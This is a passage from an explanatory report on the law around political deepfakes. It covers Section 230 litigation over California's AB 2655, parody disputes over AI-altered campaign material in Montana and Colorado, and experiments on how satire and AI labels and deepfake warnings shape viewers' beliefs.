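Mendez held that it did. Whether to remove a user's post is a typical publishing decision, and he thought that adding a label was similar to editing because it changed how the post appeared. He also relied on a second part of Section 230, which protects services that give users tools for restricting objectionable material. In his view, the state could not punish a platform for offering a reporting tool that officials considered inadequate.

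The ruling on removal is stronger than the ruling on labels. Adding a label leaves the user's video intact and publishes the platform's own words, so it is less like editing than cutting part of the video would be. But the label is still a response to a user's post, and the platform would be liable only for publishing that post without one.

On appeal, the state argues that AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial discretion, since they must remove or label whatever the law covers. X Corp. replies that someone still has to decide what the law covers. For example, a platform can't apply the satire exemption without judging what a video means. X also argues that Section 230 forbids taking away a publisher's discretion.

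The state also argues that platforms need only respond to reports and do not have to search for deepfakes. This is mostly true of the first copy of a video. The rule on later copies is less clear. It required platforms to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify later copies, but it also referred to "discovering or being alerted to" a repost, wording that might not require a search. X says Section 230 protects removal decisions whether or not a law requires monitoring.

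Finally, the state says that platforms would be liable for breaking a state law, not for publishing anything. This is the weakest argument, because it would let a state avoid Section 230 by writing any duty it liked into a statute. Before the legislature passed AB 2655, a Senate committee warned that the bill would probably face a challenge under Section 230.

A victory for X would not give satirists a right to publish on X. Section 230 protects platforms whether they remove a parody or leave up a hoax, so satirists would still depend on each company's rules and how well it applied them.

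California filed its appeal, No. 25-6138, on 19 September 2025, and the challengers submitted their briefs on 11 March 2026. No decision has been reported. Even if the state wins on Section 230, it will still face a First Amendment challenge. Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents Rumble and two of the satirists, has asked the Ninth Circuit to rule on that challenge too, arguing that AB 2655 discriminates by viewpoint and compels platforms to publish the state's labels. The appeals court could instead send the First Amendment question back to Mendez, who has already found AB 2839 unconstitutional on similar grounds.

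## When makers of deepfakes claim parody

How much weight to give the claim that a disputed deepfake is a joke depends on whether it comes from the maker or someone who shared it, and whether they said so before publication or only after a complaint. In 2026, election officials in Montana and Colorado rejected complaints about AI-made political material because they considered it satire. In Montana, the state's own lawyers had argued that the material was satire, while the maker's lawyers resisted that argument.

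### Four situations

Some makers label their work as parody from the start. Christopher Kohls put "PARODY" in the title of his Harris video before anyone had complained, so nobody could accuse him of inventing the excuse later. An early label does not prove sincerity, because a deceiver can add one to prepare a defence. It is more convincing if the maker put it where viewers would see it, has a record of similar jokes, and corrects people who take the work seriously. A maker who buries the label, or who encourages outraged commenters without telling them the clip is fake, is more likely to be using parody as a pretext. Posting an unlabelled copy from another account would be even stronger evidence of pretext.

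Other makers claim parody only after they are criticized, when they have a reason to do so whether or not it is true. A late claim can still be sincere, because satirists who think labels spoil jokes may not call their work satire until somebody objects. Bruce Blakeman's campaign for governor of New York called its AI cartoon satire only when a reporter asked about the missing disclaimer, but the cartoon's *South Park* style shows that the campaign meant to mock its opponents from the start. Drafts, staff messages and instructions to the AI tool would be useful evidence in such cases. A designer who asked for a badge as big as the candidate's head was probably joking, but a request for one that nobody could tell was fake would make that less likely. A claim of satire deserves little trust if the campaign first insisted that a recording was genuine and changed its story only after an expert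 proved otherwise.

When a label disappears through reposting or clipping, the maker and the person who reposted the file need separate assessments. Kohls's joke did not become a lie when Elon Musk shared it without the title. The assessment of the reposter depends on whether they had seen the label, whether they cropped it out, how they captioned the file, and whether they left it up after learning that people believed it. Someone who found an unlabelled copy and laughed may be sincere, unlike someone who removed the word "parody" and wrote "Finally, the truth".

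A maker can also put a satire label on something meant to be believed. Suppose a campaign fabricates a muffled recording of an opponent admitting to an unpaid tax bill, releases it the night before polling, and puts "#satire" below a long block of text. Unlike good satire, the recording would have no point for a listener who knew it was fake, which would suggest that the label is a pretext. The timing and the leaked-recording style would suggest the same. None of the 2025 and 2026 disputes described below is a clear example of this.

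### The Montana mailers

In April 2026 a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent leaflets to voters in Montana's Republican primaries. Its treasurer, Dan Bartel, is a former Republican state senator. Two of the leaflets attacked Jennifer Carlson, a former legislator running for the state House, and Eric Albus, a state representative running for the Senate. Each used a real photograph of the candidate, altered to add a pride flag and a button with pronouns. The text accused them of joining "every Democrat" to fund organisations "pushing woke nonsense", Drew reports in *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

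The accusation referred to votes for House Bill 9, which pays for cultural grants. A vote for the bill was weak evidence of progressive sympathies, since the Republican-controlled House had passed it 95 to 5 in 2023. Drew found that Bartel had voted for it too. Monforton, one of his lawyers, said Bartel now considered that vote a mistake.

A third leaflet targeted Llew Jones, a representative running for the Senate who had voted to raise the gas tax. It showed him with a petrol pump that had banknotes pouring from the nozzle and listed the price as an "arm" and a "leg". KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) described all three candidates as holding pride flags, but the court papers show that Jones's leaflet used the pump instead.

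Montana's legislature had passed a deepfake law, SB 25, the year before. It applies during the 60 days before voting begins and covers anyone "working in an official election capacity" who pays for or sponsors a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot. The deepfake must be intended to injure the candidate's or party's reputation or "otherwise deceive a voter". It must also either appear to a reasonable person to show something that did not happen, or give that person a "fundamentally different" impression from the original. The "fundamentally different" test, which resembles Delaware's, could cover a good deal of ridicule.

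Montana Code Annotated's *Use of deepfakes in election communications and electioneering communications* (2025) lets a sponsor avoid liability by adding a label. On a leaflet, the label must be in bold type of at least 12 points and state that the image "has been significantly edited by artificial intelligence" and shows speech or conduct that "falsely appears to be authentic or truthful". Bartel's leaflets had no label. The law also exempts any deepfake that "constitutes satire or parody", but the legislature did not define either word.

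Carlson and Albus complained to the Commissioner of Political Practices, Christopher Gallus, who enforces the state's campaign rules. Thomas's *Commissioner of Political Practices Fields Several Complaints About Doctored Images* identifies the third complainant as Ross Fitzgerald, the treasurer of a rival committee called Conservatives4MT, though several accounts describe him as a candidate or legislator. Fitzgerald's group was also facing a complaint under the same law.

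A candidate could sue for up to $10,000 without proving any loss. A complaint to the commissioner could lead to civil penalties and, after repeated violations, to prosecution and up to two years in prison. Bartel and his committee sued state officials on 6 May, before Gallus had decided anything. Their lawyers included the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which also represents Kohls.

### Whether voters could have believed the leaflets

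Nobody could reasonably have thought that Jones had pumped banknotes into a car, but the pictures of Carlson and Albus were believable because politicians do hold flags and wear buttons.

Carlson said two members of her church had asked why she was wearing a "she/her" pin. She heard the same question at her bank when she went to have her complaint notarised. The notary, who had known her for 27 years, said she had been thinking of taking down her Carlson campaign sign, but Carlson eventually persuaded her that the picture was fake. Albus, by contrast, said the people he spoke to believed neither the pictures nor the message, according to Flathead Beacon's *Doctored images of legislative candidates spur complaint* (2026).

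Both accounts come from candidates with an interest in the dispute, and people who meet a candidate are not typical voters. Acquaintances may also have been more likely to tell Albus what he wanted to hear. Still, Carlson's account is fairly strong evidence that the picture could have fooled a reasonable person. She described herself as a social conservative, so the pin should have seemed out of character to anyone who knew her. If someone who had known her for 27 years accepted the picture, a voter who had never met her would have had even less reason to doubt it.

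The words on the leaflet made this more likely. Voters who understood the picture as satire would see a conservative dressed up as a progressive because of a vote on grants, while those who took it literally would see a candidate who had been hiding progressive sympathies from Republican voters. The text about "woke nonsense" fits either reading, and nothing on the leaflet indicated which was right.

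Linda Reksten, a Republican representative in another district, found a similar leaflet insulting to her constituents. "They must think they're really gullible," she told Thomas. Her comment could mean that the senders expected voters to believe the picture, but it doesn't show that many did, and nobody appears to have surveyed the recipients. Drew reported that the committee had sent hundreds of the leaflets. A viral video reaches far more people, but the leaflets went directly to voters in contested primaries.

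Carlson's conversation at the bank was also an example of counter-speech, the remedy that judges in California and Hawaii preferred. It worked, but only because the two women happened to meet. Carlson could also have corrected the picture publicly, which would have reached more people, but not necessarily those who had seen the leaflet.

### Who called the leaflets satire

Bartel did not respond to reporters in April. When the lawsuit began, Monforton defended the leaflets as criticism of voting records and called Montana's legislators "the biggest crybabies in the nation". In July, Monforton and Schulman told the court in *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that Bartel's leaflets regularly used "realistic" AI-generated content, and that the flags and pins symbolised legislation the candidates had supported.

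Attorney General Austin Knudsen's lawyers then argued that the leaflets clearly fell within the satire exemption. This helped the state, because plaintiffs who face no realistic threat of enforcement have no standing to sue. Bartel's lawyers had the opposite incentive. On 17 August, Monforton and Schulman (2026) wrote in *Reply Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that it was "entirely unclear" whether the pictures qualified as imitation "for comic effect or ridicule". The Babylon Bee had faced the same problem in Hawaii.

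Three days later Gallus agreed with the attorney general. In a sworn statement, *Declaration of Commissioner Christopher J. Gallus*, Gallus (2026) found that the leaflets used "humorous or outlandish images", such as oversized buttons and money flowing through a petrol nozzle, to draw attention to voting records. This met the dictionary definitions of satire he relied on, and he considered it appropriate to dismiss all three complaints without further investigation.

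Gallus explained that his office tends to accept any complaint that meets the basic requirements, to avoid disadvantaging voters who cannot get legal advice. He had extended the deadlines because the law was new and a lawsuit was pending. But he only needed to look at the pictures to reach his conclusion, and he had received them by 4 May. He announced it on 20 August, eleven weeks after the primary and a day before a federal court was due to hear Bartel's request for an injunction.

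Schulman, the institute's lawyer, said the officials were trying to avoid a ruling. "The timing is difficult to ignore," he said in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026). His suspicion is reasonable, but his side had also changed its emphasis. He said the regulator "agrees that these images are political satire" four days after he told the court that their status was unclear.

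Gallus was clearly right about the petrol pump. His reasoning about the flags is weaker because he considered the style and purpose of the pictures but not how voters understood them. An exaggerated button may have been a visual joke, but Carlson's acquaintances apparently did not notice the exaggeration. That may not matter under an exemption that depends only on purpose, since Bartel said he intended to criticise voting records, and a picture can do that satirically even if some people miss the satire. But if the exemption also required an ordinary viewer to recognise the mockery, Gallus would have needed to examine the two flag leaflets much more closely.

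Bartel does not seem to have made a clear parody claim until the state had made it for him, so no one has shown that he made a false one. The case is better evidence of the problem with leaving the exemption undefined, since Gallus, the attorney general, the candidates and Bartel's own lawyers disagreed about whether it covered the same leaflet. Senator Janet Ellis, who sponsored SB 25, seems to have thought the flag pictures only needed a label. She described them to KTVQ as altered images of real candidates and said the law "just requires disclosure".

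### Judge Watters's ruling

Judge Susan Watters heard the case in Billings on 21 August and granted a preliminary injunction on 16 September. The state argued that Gallus's promise to dismiss the complaints had ended the dispute. Lutey reported that Watters disagreed and found that Bartel and his committee still had good reason to fear enforcement, partly because of what Gallus had done during the primary. The promise covered only the three existing complaints, and Bartel planned new leaflets for the November election.

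This was a sensible result. Gallus had not defined satire clearly enough for Bartel to know which future pictures were safe. Gallus might have ruled differently on a leaflet with a pride flag but no oversized button, and a later commissioner could have taken another view.

Watters then applied strict scrutiny, as the California and Hawaii judges had. According to the summary in AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, she held that SB 25 restricted speech by content and viewpoint. She accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest but found the law was not narrowly tailored to serve it. In that account, she based her ruling on these defects, not on a finding that the leaflets were satire.

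A flattering fake could meet the law's intent requirement, because the definition includes an intent to "otherwise deceive a voter". A picture that added a military medal to a candidate's jacket might be an example. The finding on viewpoint is still understandable, because the law also refers to an intent to injure a candidate's reputation, and Bartel's lawyers argued that it left flattering fakes alone and said that the state had not disputed this.

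Bartel's lawyers, Monforton and Schulman, made a cleverer argument about counter-speech. Knudsen had said that reasonable people would recognise a deepfake in "the vast majority of cases". The lawyers replied that, if so, correcting one should be easy. This answers Knudsen's argument but does not settle the question, because obvious fakes need little correction. The state should have been concerned with the minority that people believe, which, on Carlson's account, included the picture of her.

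The lawyers also objected to the label's wording. Knudsen compared the label to notices about who paid for an advertisement, an argument California had also tried. Monforton and Schulman answered that Bartel would have to state on the same leaflet that Senator Dunwell "voted to raise the gas tax" and that the leaflet showed conduct which only appeared truthful. Some voters might then doubt the accusation about the vote as well as the picture. This is a good objection to Montana's wording. A label stating only that AI had altered the picture would have avoided the problem, and Carlson's acquaintances would still have had an answer to their question.

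MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports a provisional decision on SB 25, not a final judgment. The injunction protects only Bartel and his committee, because Watters followed the limits the Supreme Court set on broader orders in *Trump v. CASA*. Bartel could therefore run his advertisements in the general election without a label, while Conservatives4MT, whose treasurer had complained about him, remained subject to the law.

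### The cashier video in Colorado

In Colorado, by contrast, the maker of a video argued that it was satire, and state election officials disagreed. The Independence Institute, a conservative think tank, published the video in June 2026. It shows an AI-generated likeness of Cathy Kipp, a Democratic state senator, working as a grocery cashier. The fake Kipp refuses to give a customer change and says the money should go to education.

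Kipp had co-sponsored the legislation behind Proposition NN, a ballot measure that let the state keep revenue it would otherwise have refunded to taxpayers. Supporters expected about $4.6 billion of it to go to public education over ten years. The video portrayed the policy as a shop assistant keeping the customer's money.

The only disclaimer was a joke that read, "AI generated content because who gets a human cashier these days?" It appeared for about three seconds in much smaller letters than the other text. Colorado's 2024 deepfake law requires a disclaimer as large as the captions, so Kipp complained in August. The state's Elections Division took up the case in September and concluded that the institute had broken the law.

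Hearing officer Macon Cowles agreed that the disclaimer was inadequate but dismissed the complaint because the law exempts satire and parody. Colorado's legislature, like Montana's, had not defined either term. Focal News' *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (2026) reported the decision on 25 November, three weeks after voters approved Proposition NN. Kipp cannot file the complaint again.

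The division had argued that the exemption did not apply because the video's purpose was political advocacy, not satire, and because the video did not parody anything identifiable that Kipp had said or done. The first argument is unconvincing because political satire is usually a form of advocacy. The second gives some reason to doubt that the video was parody, though imitating Kipp's appearance is still imitation. It does little to show that the video was not satire, since a satirist can exaggerate a politician's policy without copying a statement.

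The institute's lawyer, David Lane, argued that no reasonable person would believe the scene. That is persuasive, because few people would expect a state senator to work a till and refuse to hand over change. The disclaimer was too small and brief to inform many viewers, but its joke also supports the parody claim. The institute wrote it before anyone complained, so it is evidence that the scene was meant to be funny when it was published.

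The disclaimer would have been less useful once people began sharing the video, because anyone who clipped the joke without those three seconds would have removed it, perhaps without noticing. Montana's law requires text that stays readable throughout a video and takes up at least 4% of the picture's height, and such text would survive most clipping. But the requirement applies only to people "working in an official election capacity" who pay for or sponsor the material. An unpaid supporter who cropped out the text and posted the result would probably not be covered.

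### Other disputes of 2025 and 2026

The disputes differ most in who called the material a joke. In New York, the Blakeman campaign did so itself. In the Hungarian and Scottish cases that reached Meta's Oversight Board, Meta inferred comic intent, and its explanations do not mention any claim by the uploaders that they were joking.

| Dispute | Label | Who called it satire or comedy | Known reach | Outcome |
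|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana: candidates with flags and buttons | None | The state's lawyers and regulator, after complaints | Hundreds of leaflets | Regulator said he would dismiss the complaints; a judge then barred enforcement against the maker |
| Montana: candidate with petrol pump | None | The same | Not reported | The same |
| Colorado: senator as cashier | A small joke about AI, for about three seconds | The maker's lawyer, in response to a complaint | Not reported | Complaint dismissed as satire and parody |
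| New York: cartoon of Kathy Hochul and Zohran Mamdani | None at first, then an AI tag on the post | The maker's campaign, after a reporter asked | Not reported | No enforcement known |
| Hungary: Péter Magyar losing his temper | No high-risk label from Meta | Meta, after user reports | Hundreds of user reports; views not reported | User deleted the post before the Board ruled |
| Scotland: councillor on refugees | No high-risk label from Meta | Meta, after user reports | Not reported | Board ordered removal as hate speech |

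The makers in all three American states were conservatives or Republicans, but the Montana leaflets were part of a fight between Republicans. Three states are far too few to show that one side makes more parody claims, or more false ones.

People accused of making deepfakes can also raise defences other than parody. In another Montana case, someone complained that a candidate's campaign had used a picture "intended to make her look unappealing". *Barker Response to COPP Complaint* answered that an authentic photograph is not a deepfake. If that defence was right, Brad Barker had no need to claim satire. Thomas recorded neither a satire claim nor a decision in the complaint against Conservatives4MT, which concerned leaflets about several Senate races.

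### How often a parody claim succeeds

In these American cases, officials rejected four complaints on the ground of satire, three in Montana and one in Colorado. They made only two decisions, because Gallus dealt with the Montana complaints together. The Colorado decision is the clearer success for a parody claim, because the maker relied on the exemption, the state opposed it, and the hearing officer accepted it despite an inadequate label. In Montana, the regulator applied the exemption while the maker's lawyers were saying it might not apply, and the later injunction rested on the First Amendment.

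Kohls's cases do not add to the count because he sued before any state had tried to enforce its law against him. The Hungarian and Scottish cases do not add to it either, because neither uploader is known to have claimed parody.

Nobody has counted the parody claims made about political deepfakes, so their success rate is unknown. Most claims probably never reach an official, because somebody has to complain first and targets have reasons not to. Reksten did not file a complaint about the leaflet in her district. Albus told a reporter in April that he would not complain because he didn't want to "dignify" the leaflets, though he changed his mind within days. At the time of the Colorado decision, two more deepfake complaints were awaiting review there.

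The known cases are also unusual because they involve people with lawyers. The same legal group backed Bartel and Kohls, and the Independence Institute could contest the state's findings at a hearing. An ordinary person who received a warning letter might delete a sincere joke, and nobody would record it as a failed parody claim. A deceiver whose target decided not to complain would also go unrecorded, and would escape without having to prove anything.

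No official in these cases found that a maker had falsely claimed parody. That does not show that false claims are rare, because neither the Montana nor the Colorado decision required deciding whether the maker was honest. Gallus concluded that the leaflets were satirical without examining drafts or messages. If regulators can apply an exemption by looking only at the finished work, a deceiver might qualify by adding an exaggerated detail.

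The delays limit what either side gains from winning. The Montana regulator announced his view after the primary, and the Colorado decision became public after the vote on Proposition NN. Both makers campaigned under threat of penalties for work that officials later accepted. If the material had been a serious deception, the candidates would have waited just as long for a remedy.

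## What viewers believe: experiments on satire and labels

Judges and regulators have mostly had to guess how viewers interpret a political parody. Researchers have tested some of these guesses, although much of the evidence comes from written satire or from deepfakes that were easier to spot than current ones. Most of the studies measured belief (whether people think the depicted event happened), and some also measured attitudes (what people then think of the person or policy). None of the studies below measured how people voted.

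### How often people believe satire

The best figures come from a six-month survey by the polling company YouGov in 2019. Every two weeks it asked a panel of Americans about ten false political claims that had recently attracted a lot of attention on Facebook. Of the 120 claims, 48 came from satirical sites such as The Onion and The Babylon Bee. Poulsen, Bond and Garrett analysed the answers of 480 Democrats and Republicans in *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news* (2023). On average, 7% of them called a satirical claim "definitely true", compared with 9% for other falsehoods. The figure for individual satirical claims ranged from less than 3% to about 16%.

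Some of these answers were probably insincere. In a similar survey after the 2020 election, an average of 4% of people, perhaps to support their party, answered "definitely true" to statements invented for the survey. Only a few per cent of people may therefore have sincerely and confidently believed the average satirical claim, though the figure was well above that for the most widely believed claims. Many other people were unsure. The average answer for satirical claims was 2.35 on a scale from 1 ("definitely false") to 4 ("definitely true"), a little below the midpoint of 2.5.

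Poulsen and colleagues rewrote each satirical headline as a plain statement and showed respondents only that statement, without the source or picture. For instance, they asked whether Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had claimed not to speak English to avoid questions about her Green New Deal. Their figures therefore don't show how many readers of the original articles were fooled, and some respondents may have been guessing about a claim they had never come across. But the method resembles what happens when somebody repeats a joke as news or reposts it without its title.

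Politics affected which jokes people believed. About 20% of Republicans, but only 7% of Democrats, thought it definitely true that Ilhan Omar, a Democratic member of Congress, had called being Jewish an inherently hostile act, a claim from The Babylon Bee. *Too many people think satirical news is real*, from Ohio State News, reports that at least 15% of Republicans confidently believed eight of the 23 claims from The Bee. Democrats more often believed claims from The Onion, and almost one in eight was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Donald Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

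Republicans believed more of the 120 falsehoods than Democrats did, but the gap was smaller for satirical claims than for the others. People were also less inclined to believe a claim that suited their own party if it came from satire.

In the survey, people were more likely to believe claims from stories with more Facebook engagement, and this relationship was stronger for satire. Once a satirical story had about 50,000 likes, comments and shares, people were no longer more sceptical of it than of other falsehoods. The survey can't show whether popularity made the claims seem credible or believable satire spread further.

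These results may not apply to AI-made video. Written satire has fewer signs of humour than a televised sketch, in which an audience often laughs at the punchline, so people might recognise video satire more easily. But a voice clone over real campaign footage has no laughter either, and it looks like evidence. Viewers can also misunderstand a real comedian. Many conservatives thought that Stephen Colbert, who played a conservative pundit on television, sincerely held the views he was mocking. Unlike viewers fooled by a voice clone, though, they were right that he had said the words.

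### What a satire label does

Judge Mendez's claim that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke" is partly a prediction that people will enjoy a labelled parody less than an unlabelled one. Even if he is right, a label might prevent enough false belief to justify the lost enjoyment, so its effect on belief matters too.

Labelling a false story as satire seems to reduce belief in it more than other warnings do. *Flagging Facebook Falsehoods* (Garrett and Poulsen, 2019) compared three labels for inaccurate political posts: disputed by fact-checkers, disputed by other users, and published by a self-described source of humour. In the first of its two studies, an online experiment with 218 people, the humour label was the most effective. According to Ohio State News, people who saw a satire label were less likely to believe or share the story, and they said they valued the warning.

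One possible explanation is that people can tell from a satire label why the false story exists. To believe a fact-checker's label, readers have to accept that a publisher was wrong, which they may resist if they like the publisher. When a story is labeled satire, they can reject the claim without thinking badly of whoever wrote it.

Satirists might be less pleased that the label reduced sharing and made the source seem less credible to readers. But the drop in sharing is weak evidence that labels spoil satire. Some people may have understood the story and found it less fun to share with a label. Others may have stopped sharing because they had mistaken it for news, in which case the satirist lost only readers who had missed the joke. The sample was also small, and the posts were not deepfakes.

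Lu and Yuan (2024), in *I know it's a deepfake*, came closer to testing the judge's claim. Their two experiments, with 2,808 American participants, used deepfake parodies in which politicians took opposing positions on climate change. Some participants saw a disclaimer about AI before the video. The disclaimer affected how well people understood the video and whether they recognised it as parody. Both were associated with enjoyment and with how far people discounted the message or argued against it.

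This suggests that a label's effect on enjoyment depends partly on whether viewers would have understood the joke without it. A disclaimer at the start takes away the surprise that The Onion defended, but viewers who would have missed the parody have no surprise to lose and might enjoy the video more once they know what it is.

Lu and Yuan tested an AI notice rather than a parody label, and the links they found with enjoyment are correlations. Mendez's claim is therefore plausible for some viewers but unproven as a general rule. A better test would show people the same parody with the word "parody" before, beside or after it, or with no label, then ask how funny it was and whether the politician really said the words.

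### What an AI label does

An AI label makes people somewhat more doubtful of content, though it does not identify the content as a joke. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment with a random sample of British adults, half of whom read an article labelled as AI-generated, while the rest read the same article without the label. Those who saw the label thought the article less accurate, but the label had limited effects beyond that. Because the sample was random, this is stronger evidence than most studies of the subject, which rely on online survey volunteers. But the article was only text, so readers had no footage to weigh against the label.

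*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews earlier experiments, reports that people were less likely to believe misleading posts that carried either an AI label or a warning that the content might mislead. The AI label alone did little to reduce their desire to engage with the posts, and the warning was better at discouraging them from sharing misinformation. This is a reason for satirists to prefer a plain AI label, since it might correct some false beliefs without losing them much of their audience.

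The review also reports that people distrust headlines with an AI label partly because they assume AI did all the work. A label that distinguishes "generated" from "modified" might reduce this problem. The EU's set has a basic "AI" icon, one for fully AI-generated content and one for human-made content altered with AI, according to PPC Land's *EU publishes free AI labelling icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*.

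The Commission tested the icons on users before publishing them. Its page *EU Icons for labelling AI-generated content* reports that "performance improved across all measures" when text such as "modified" accompanied the basic icon. CADE's *EU publishes icons for labelling AI-generated content* describes the improvement only as better recognition. Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* says the tests took place across EU member states and that the measures included how noticeable and clear the icons were.

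The Commission does not appear to have published its method, the number of participants or how much the text helped. The result is plausible, because two letters in a corner are easy to miss or misunderstand. It supports adding a word to the icon, as the EU's code of practice encourages. But how noticeable and clear the icon is doesn't show whether viewers still believe the politician's words, or whether the icon spoils a joke.

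### Deepfakes that people know are fake

Labelling laws rest on the assumption that people will disregard a deepfake once they know it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested this assumption in three experiments. In the first two, Americans watched a deepfake of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers made the video by putting one actor's face onto another. In the third, participants in Britain watched an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, admitting that she had eaten meat.

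Before watching the video, some participants read a specific warning that it had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". In the second experiment, others read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version in which slot machine noise hid the admission. The table shows how many people in each group thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

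| Experiment | No warning | General warning | Specific warning | Admission hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: official, 2022 | – | – | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| 2: official, 2023 | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| 3: influencer, 2024 | 87.5% | – | 56.0% | – |

The specific warning reduced the share of people who relied on the deepfake by 39 percentage points in the second experiment and by 31 in the third. But many people still relied on the confession after being told it was fake. Some of them may not have believed the warning, so the researchers also looked separately at people who agreed that the video was a deepfake. About half of these people still used it to conclude that the person was guilty (28 of 52 in the first experiment, 21 of 47 in the second and 15 of 30 in the third).

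These numbers are small, and a more serious problem with the design is that participants had to answer questions about John Carter, a made-up person in a made-up situation. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that this may have confused some people, but point out that film audiences readily judge a character guilty while knowing the film is fiction. However, a filmgoer who calls a character guilty is describing the plot and has not been misled, and some participants may have treated Carter's confession the same way.

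*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people in Britain. Participants read about a fictional hit-and-run. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver, while a control group saw no video. Some viewers first read that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false".

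The warning again lowered people's ratings of the politician's guilt, but warned viewers still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than the control group did. The warning accounted for about 13% of the variation in the ratings in the first experiment and 6% in the second, after allowing for the other factors tested. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. With the warning and the unflattering introduction, the video still had about half the effect it had with no warning and the flattering introduction.

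These experiments had better comparison groups, but they still involved fictional people and left participants with no other suspect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people may keep using a discredited accusation because they dislike a gap in their account of what happened. Viewers already know something about a famous politician's views, however, and the researchers think warnings may work better when a deepfake contradicts what a well-known person has said or done. A deepfake of Kamala Harris calling herself a "diversity hire" would be an example.

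On the other hand, participants had to look at the warning for at least five seconds before the video started. People scrolling through a feed may not notice a small icon, so real labels could easily have less effect than those in the experiments.

The results give some support to the experts who told courts in California and Hawaii that political deepfakes are "sticky". They also suggest that the disclaimers in those states' laws would not have fully protected a candidate.

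### Older deepfakes and visible flaws

Viewers in these experiments often relied on flaws in the picture. In the third of Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, 24 of the 30 people who accepted that the video was fake after a specific warning mentioned something about the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only six mentioned the warning. *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) describes such flaws as the main sign of AI-generated content, even as deepfakes improve. As the flaws disappear, viewers will have to rely more on the label, which many of these participants seem to have given little weight.

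Earlier research should therefore be treated with caution. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) reports more encouraging results for labels, but its deepfakes of Joe Biden were made with some of the earliest software available, and the researchers reduced the quality of the real videos to match. Most previous experiments on deepfake warnings used satirical videos that were already public, so participants might have recognised them.

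People were poor at spotting even older deepfakes. PsyPost's *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes even with prior warnings* reports that only 21.6% of participants could pick out the deepfake from five videos, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. A general warning that some videos are fake is therefore little help in deciding which ones.

Clark and Lewandowsky chose serious deepfakes because they were not sure that people would react the same way to satirical ones. For the same reason, their results may not apply to satire. Someone who watches an official confess is looking for facts about the official, but someone watching a parody may be looking for a joke. The finding that viewers are still influenced after a warning therefore applies most directly to deepfakes meant to be taken seriously, including those falsely labeled as satire.

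### Attitudes towards politicians

A deepfake can change what people think of a politician even if they don't believe it. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a 2021 experiment with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Some participants read advice on spotting false news before seeing a deepfake, and others saw a fact-check afterwards. Participants found the deepfakes much less believable than genuine material, probably because the politicians said such strange things, but their support for the politicians still fell.

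This is a reason to doubt that disclosure repairs the damage done by a serious deepfake. The implications for parody are less clear, because parody is often meant to change people's opinions. A cartoon can persuade readers that a minister is too close to the banks without making them believe that the drawn scene took place, and a deepfake parody could do the same. The law has a much better reason to act when people think worse of a politician because they believe a false claim than when they find the criticism convincing.

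Labelling written political messages as AI-generated also did not make them less persuasive in an experiment with more than 1,500 Americans, described in PsyPost's *Slapping an AI-generated label on political messages*. Yet 92% of participants believed the label about who had written the message. It is reasonable to be persuaded anyway, since an argument for a policy can be good whoever wrote it. But a fake recording's effect depends on the claim that somebody said the words, so this result should not be applied to deepfakes without further evidence.

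Lu found in *Fighting fake news with fake faces* that satirical deepfakes can make people's beliefs more accurate. Some of the 1,346 participants watched a deepfake of a person retracting false claims that the person had spread. The serious, humorous and satirical versions all reduced belief in the claims, but none changed support for policies. Among people who supported the person shown, the purely humorous version worked better than the satirical one. Mockery may be less effective with the target's supporters, who are often the people a satirist most wants to persuade.

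Labels may also change what viewers think of the people who use them. Researchers at New York University showed people advertisements for two invented candidates, and the results suggest that AI labels might hurt candidates, according to Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024). This gives some support to Barata Mir's concern that a compulsory label could discredit people who use AI openly. But voters judge a candidate partly on honesty, and they may not hold a comedian to the same standard.

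None of these attitude changes shows that votes would change. A viewer can think slightly less of a candidate and still prefer them to the alternative, and an opinion measured minutes after a video may not last until polling day.

### What happens to unlabelled content

When only some false items carry a warning, people tend to find the others more credible, which researchers call the implied truth effect. Readers may assume that someone checked the unlabelled items and found nothing wrong. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the effect persists even after researchers explain how the labelling works.

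AI labels can cause a similar mistake. *Unspectacular Feed* describes an experiment in which labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI-generated images. But the labels also made them more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI images. People seem to have used the label to judge whether a claim was true, although it indicated only where the image came from.

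General warnings about deepfakes can also make people distrust real videos. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, people who watched the real video of Carter's confession without a warning rated his guilt at 2.18 on a scale from −3 to 3. Those who had read a general warning rated it at 1.49, though they were not significantly more likely to think the video was fake. Many viewers who were falsely warned that this specific video was a deepfake believed the warning. A politician who had really confessed to something could benefit from either effect.

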